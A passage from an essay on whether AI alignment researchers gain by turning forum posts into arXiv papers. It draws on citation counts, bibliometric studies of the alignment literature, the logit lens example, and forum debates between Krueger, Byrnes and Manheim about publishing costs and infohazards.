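In August 2022 Manheim reported that the Goodhart paper, one of his three examples, had received 57 citations in about four and a half years, 7 of them in the first year. Google hadn't yet indexed any citations of the other two, the agent foundations paper and the MTAIR report, which were both much newer. Manheim didn't mind that the agent foundations paper got less attention, because it had taken less work and gave people a more authoritative reference for its arguments.

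The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page provides a rough benchmark. AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a US organisation averaged 48.1 citations each, and those with an author at a Chinese organisation averaged 35.5. The Goodhart paper did respectably by comparison, although the periods differ and a few famous papers probably raise the averages far above what a typical paper gets.

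*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) had some readers outside machine learning. Manheim and Garrabrant chose cs.AI as its main category and cross-listed it in general finance and statistical machine learning. The finance listing probably explains why RePEc, an index of economics research, includes it. One of the works RePEc lists as citing it is Oliver Braganza's 2019 model of how scientists choose their sample sizes. In May 2026, RePEc's *David Manheim* page showed only 21 citations for all of Manheim's works in the index, but a forum post would have had trouble reaching those readers.

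The two most prominent alignment papers with forum versions provide weaker evidence about arXiv's effect. Hubinger and colleagues put *Risks from Learned Optimization* on arXiv five days after the forum series began, so there was no real period when academics had only the posts. Nanda's grokking research was available only as forum posts until Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) released *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* on arXiv. But the rewriting, the extra co-authors and the conference publication could each also have brought in citations.

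### A post that spread without arXiv

Forum posts can influence machine-learning research without a preprint. The best-known case is the "logit lens", which nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in the post *interpreting GPT*.

The language model in that post, GPT-2, turns each piece of its input text into a list of 1,600 numbers and changes the list layer by layer. It converts the final list into a score, called a logit, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and predicts the next one from those scores. nostalgebraist applied the same conversion to lists from the middle layers and found that those results made sense too. Researchers could use this to watch a prediction develop from layer to layer.

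When Nora Belrose and colleagues published the "tuned lens" on arXiv in 2023, they kept the name "logit lens" for the earlier method and presented theirs as a refinement of it.

Examples chosen by how well they did are poor evidence of whether arXiv makes a difference. Comparing this post with Manheim's two uncited papers would suggest that it doesn't, while comparing the Goodhart paper with some forgotten post would suggest that it does. Authors are also more likely to convert their better work, so converted posts would probably collect more citations even if arXiv did nothing for them.

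The logit lens also lent itself to citation. It is a short procedure that anyone with access to a model's internals can try, and people who use it in a paper need something to cite. Readers can absorb a conceptual argument without using it in a way that calls for a citation. Google Scholar also covers the forums inconsistently, so citation counts for forum posts are unreliable.

A funder could test this more cleanly by listing 40 suitable posts whose authors agree to take part, paying to convert a random half, and counting the citations to every version a few years later. At the $6,000 to $8,000 estimated earlier for a full rewrite, 20 conversions would cost $120,000 to $160,000. One highly cited paper, like the Goodhart paper, could dominate the averages, so it would be better to compare how many posts in each half were cited at least once from outside the alignment field.

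### Studies of the alignment literature

Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers for *Researching Alignment Research*, a study of the field as a whole. They used the language model SPECTER to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for related work, and an algorithm to sort the results into five clusters. They then skimmed the clusters and labelled them agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment (which includes language models), AI governance and value alignment.

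Most of the work on alignment foundations was on the forum. According to the LessWrong summary *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, this cluster contains most of the field's seminal work but remains "insular". Comparatively few researchers produced this work, and it had little connection to the more applied clusters.

The most isolated research is also the research that stays on the forum, which fits the case for cross-posting, but the isolation may have come first. Someone who writes theory for a small circle of colleagues has little reason to put it on arXiv, and posting it there wouldn't make it relevant to people who train language models.

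The team acknowledged that formatting differences between posts and papers bias the measurements, so some of the distance between clusters could come from style. Their first set of arXiv papers also came largely from bibliographies compiled in 2020 or earlier, which made alignment research on arXiv appear to be declining. After they trained a classifier to find more alignment papers in cs.AI, the apparent decline became rapid growth. The added papers filled some of the gap between alignment foundations and agent alignment, so the field was less divided than it had first appeared. Similar wording is only indirect evidence that researchers cite each other.

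The team published their own study as both a preprint and a shorter forum version, and asked anyone who used their dataset to cite the preprint.

Thibodeau also ran a survey with other colleagues in 2022. According to *Unintentional AI safety research*, about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research. The same post notes that 15,920 people submitted papers to the NeurIPS conference in 2019, while the Alignment Forum had at most about 100 members in 2021. Many more people read the forum than belong to it, but a preprint's potential audience is clearly much larger.

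Other researchers have studied whether preprints in general attract citations. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints*, by Sergey Feldman, Kyle Lo and Waleed Ammar (2018), covers papers accepted by top computer science conferences. Papers posted to arXiv before acceptance got 65 per cent more citations in the following year than those posted afterwards. The comparison adjusted for the authors' citation records, the conference, and how long each paper had been on arXiv. In biology, Darwin Fu and Jacob Hughey (2019) found that journal articles with a preprint had 36 per cent more citations than those without.

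Neither study shows that the preprints caused the difference. Authors may be quicker to share the papers they are proudest of, and adjusting for their earlier records doesn't correct for this. Both studies also cover work that passed peer review and would have found academic readers anyway. A forum post starts with far fewer academic readers, so it might gain more from arXiv, or it might gain less because no conference or journal will bring people to the preprint.

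### Krueger's case for publishing

Alignment researchers have mostly argued from experience because little has been measured. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, started the best-known argument in 2023 with "Publish or Perish", a short LessWrong post that condenses several conversations with safety researchers outside academia.

Krueger urged safety researchers to write up their work properly and submit it to machine-learning conferences. They replied that it sounded like a lot of work, and that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Krueger answered that someone they had never met might have valuable expertise, and that machine-learning researchers were becoming more interested in safety as AI systems improved. The safety researchers conceded the point but said they didn't know how to write such papers and had no time to learn. Krueger concluded that their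 funding should depend on producing work that outsiders can read.

One commenter objected that thousands of academics already work under that condition, and asked what a dozen more would change. Someone replied that those academics aren't funded to work on the right things. That is fair, but the right work might not survive the same pressure, because people who have to publish tend to choose projects that will produce publishable results.

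Krueger added, "cynically", that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to come and talk to them and nobody more skilled demolishes or overtakes their work. Another commenter found this hard to follow, since anyone can read the Alignment Forum for free, while many journals charge for access. Others thought the researchers meant what they had said about the burden of publishing. Krueger replied that the claim was about the effect of their behaviour and didn't accuse them of bad motives.

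A post can be free to read and still make sense only to people who have talked to its author. Putting such a post on arXiv as a PDF, with the text unchanged, wouldn't help outsiders much. They need definitions and a comparison with earlier work, which are the parts of turning a post into a paper that take the most work.

### Byrnes and Manheim on the cost

Steven Byrnes, whose introductory series arXiv had rejected, disagreed with Krueger. Byrnes had worked on alignment full-time for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper about it, and had no immediate plans to publish one.

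The first objection was the time it would take. Byrnes thought that for some people and projects, getting results into a machine-learning conference would halve the research they did and shared with colleagues, or worse if it also changed what they chose to work on. Byrnes compared alignment to climate modelling, where specialists should spend most of their time improving the models with other specialists, in their own jargon, and leave writing for the public to people who like it.

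Byrnes also argued that academics do read blog posts. Many machine-learning papers come with a blog post, which is usually more accessible than the paper. Anyone able to write a conference paper could write a post without alignment jargon, and because plenty of conference papers find few readers, Byrnes thought such a post would be about as likely as a paper to reach machine-learning researchers.

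Byrnes's own experience was with neuroscientists. Byrnes wrote posts for them, emailed them for comments before publishing anything about their work, and sent them questions about their papers. Byrnes was confident that this had spread the ideas to far more neuroscientists than spending the same time on papers would have. Some authors told Byrnes that probably nobody except their collaborators and referees had read their paper so closely.

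That story is a warning that publishing a paper doesn't guarantee readers. It is weaker evidence for blogging, because Byrnes had no count of readers and couldn't observe what effect the papers would have had. Manheim replied that Byrnes was unusually proactive and had a PhD, and that early-career researchers struggle to be taken seriously without some visible record. A shy author with no credentials can't easily copy Byrnes's method.

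Manheim answered mainly that authors publish too little because they weigh the benefits to themselves instead of those to the field. Byrnes countered that incentives often push the other way, because visible signs of progress bring grants, jobs and status, which tempts people to neglect actual progress.

Manheim and Byrnes could both be right, about different people. A university researcher needs publications, while someone whose money and reputation come entirely from the alignment community gains little from explaining the work to outsiders. Byrnes suggested that Manheim might have had this in mind, and agreed that some outreach to machine-learning researchers was worthwhile, but leaned towards thinking the field already did slightly too much. Safety researchers in computer science departments constantly do such outreach, and Byrnes expected good ideas to reach other academics through them.

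Byrnes and Manheim hardly disagreed about arXiv itself. Both saw a preprint as a way to get many of the benefits of publication without going through review. The author loses the reviewers' feedback, but Manheim pointed out that an author could get some of it by also submitting the paper to a journal, then deciding after reading the reviews whether to continue. So most of Byrnes's case is about conferences. Still, a hundred hours spent on conversion is time taken from research, which could be reason enough for a theorist with more ideas than time to skip it.

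### What machine-learning readers said

One participant in the discussion, who worked in mainstream machine learning, had been frustrated as a student by papers that seemed designed to impress reviewers. But this person often found research on LessWrong even harder to understand, and had heard the same from colleagues who didn't know the safety literature. They recommended arXiv as a way to avoid conference reviewing, which they called "atrocious".

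Another commenter had shown forum articles to people working in machine learning. Some hadn't heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others said the writing had too little connection to code and mathematics for them to judge whether it was right or wrong.

A preprint might help a little with the first reaction, because it at least looks like the work of someone in the profession. But arXiv doesn't give an unknown author a reputation, and these readers trusted journals to filter work for them. The second reaction is to the missing mathematics, which an author could add to the forum post. A preprint without it would get the same response.

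These are a few people's recollections in a thread that probably attracted readers who already cared about the subject. But they come from members of the intended audience, unlike most of the discussion.

### Open comments and peer review

Some forum users thought academics should be the ones to change. A neuroscientist who had moved to publishing on LessWrong argued that comments arrive at once, while slow peer review delays the exchange of ideas. Experts discuss journal articles mostly in private, but everyone can read the discussion under a post. The neuroscientist also said that someone had proposed a similar system for neuroscience around 2003, and blamed academic culture for the failure to adopt it.

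Open comments work only if some of the commenters know the relevant research. An outside reader complained of "breath-taking" ignorance of existing research among forum users, citing a discussion about applying the mathematics of complex systems to language models. The participants wrote as if nobody had tried this before. If forum users have all missed the same research, more comments from them won't fix that.

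Others argued about Robin Hanson, the economist whose blog gave rise to LessWrong. One commenter quoted a 2020 essay, "Blogging is dead, long live sites", whose author credited Hanson with about 100 academic publications, two big books and some 3,000 blog posts, and asked which would turn out to be his biggest contribution. Another commenter replied, "Obviously the blog posts," arguing that hardly anyone Hanson had influenced could name the papers. The quoted passage also included Hanson's view that amateurs neglect rigorous methods, so their work appeals less widely and doesn't last as long.

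Authors who cross-post don't have to choose. They can take the forum's comments first, correct the mistakes and then submit the paper.

### Hazardous ideas

A different worry is that cross-posting will reach the wrong machine-learning researchers. Work meant to make AI safer can also help people build more capable systems, and alignment researchers call information that could do such harm an "infohazard". One commenter under Brauner's post said that some researchers avoid publicizing their reports so as not to speed up AI development. Another acknowledged the concern but considered it negligible for arXiv. Kirchner and colleagues noted that their dataset might lack some important topics because concerns about infohazards had kept people from writing about them.

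The original post is already public, so cross-posting adds risk only by bringing in more readers. The more readers it brings, the more seriously an author has to take that risk. A company could do little with a paper on why people work on agent foundations, but it could use a method for making training more efficient. The time to decide whether to share such work is before the forum post goes up, especially now that LessWrong serves plain text to AI agents and authors can no longer rely on a post staying obscure.

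### Publishing in 2025 and 2026

About two years after Krueger's post, a LessWrong user reviewing it wrote that the community had moved significantly towards academic publishing, but that the post's message was still neglected. Someone who had earlier defended the researchers' motives came to agree with Krueger for a different reason, which was that the plan had been to do the research first and tell the world when the time was right, and now they were "out of time".

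Some researchers now routinely publish both forum posts and academic papers. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, about removing a standard component of language models to make them easier to analyse, has both a LessWrong post and a paper accepted to ICLR 2026. Experimental work like this suits a conference, while the planned alignment journal is meant for work that doesn't. arXiv's 2025 rule on position papers has made such a journal more useful.

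In *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, a 2026 thread asking for a citation tool, Yalvacer said that most AI posts on the forum aren't fit for policy reports to cite, but that many of the suitable ones have no version on a more citable platform. One reply suggested telling authors that people are more likely to cite them if their username is their real name. Using a real name takes almost no effort and helps even if the author never writes a paper.

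arXiv received about twice as many submissions in September 2026 as two years earlier, so people who browse its listings probably give each paper less attention than they did when Brauner recommended the site. Being found through search and being cited don't depend on anyone noticing a paper on the day it appears, so those benefits should hold up better.
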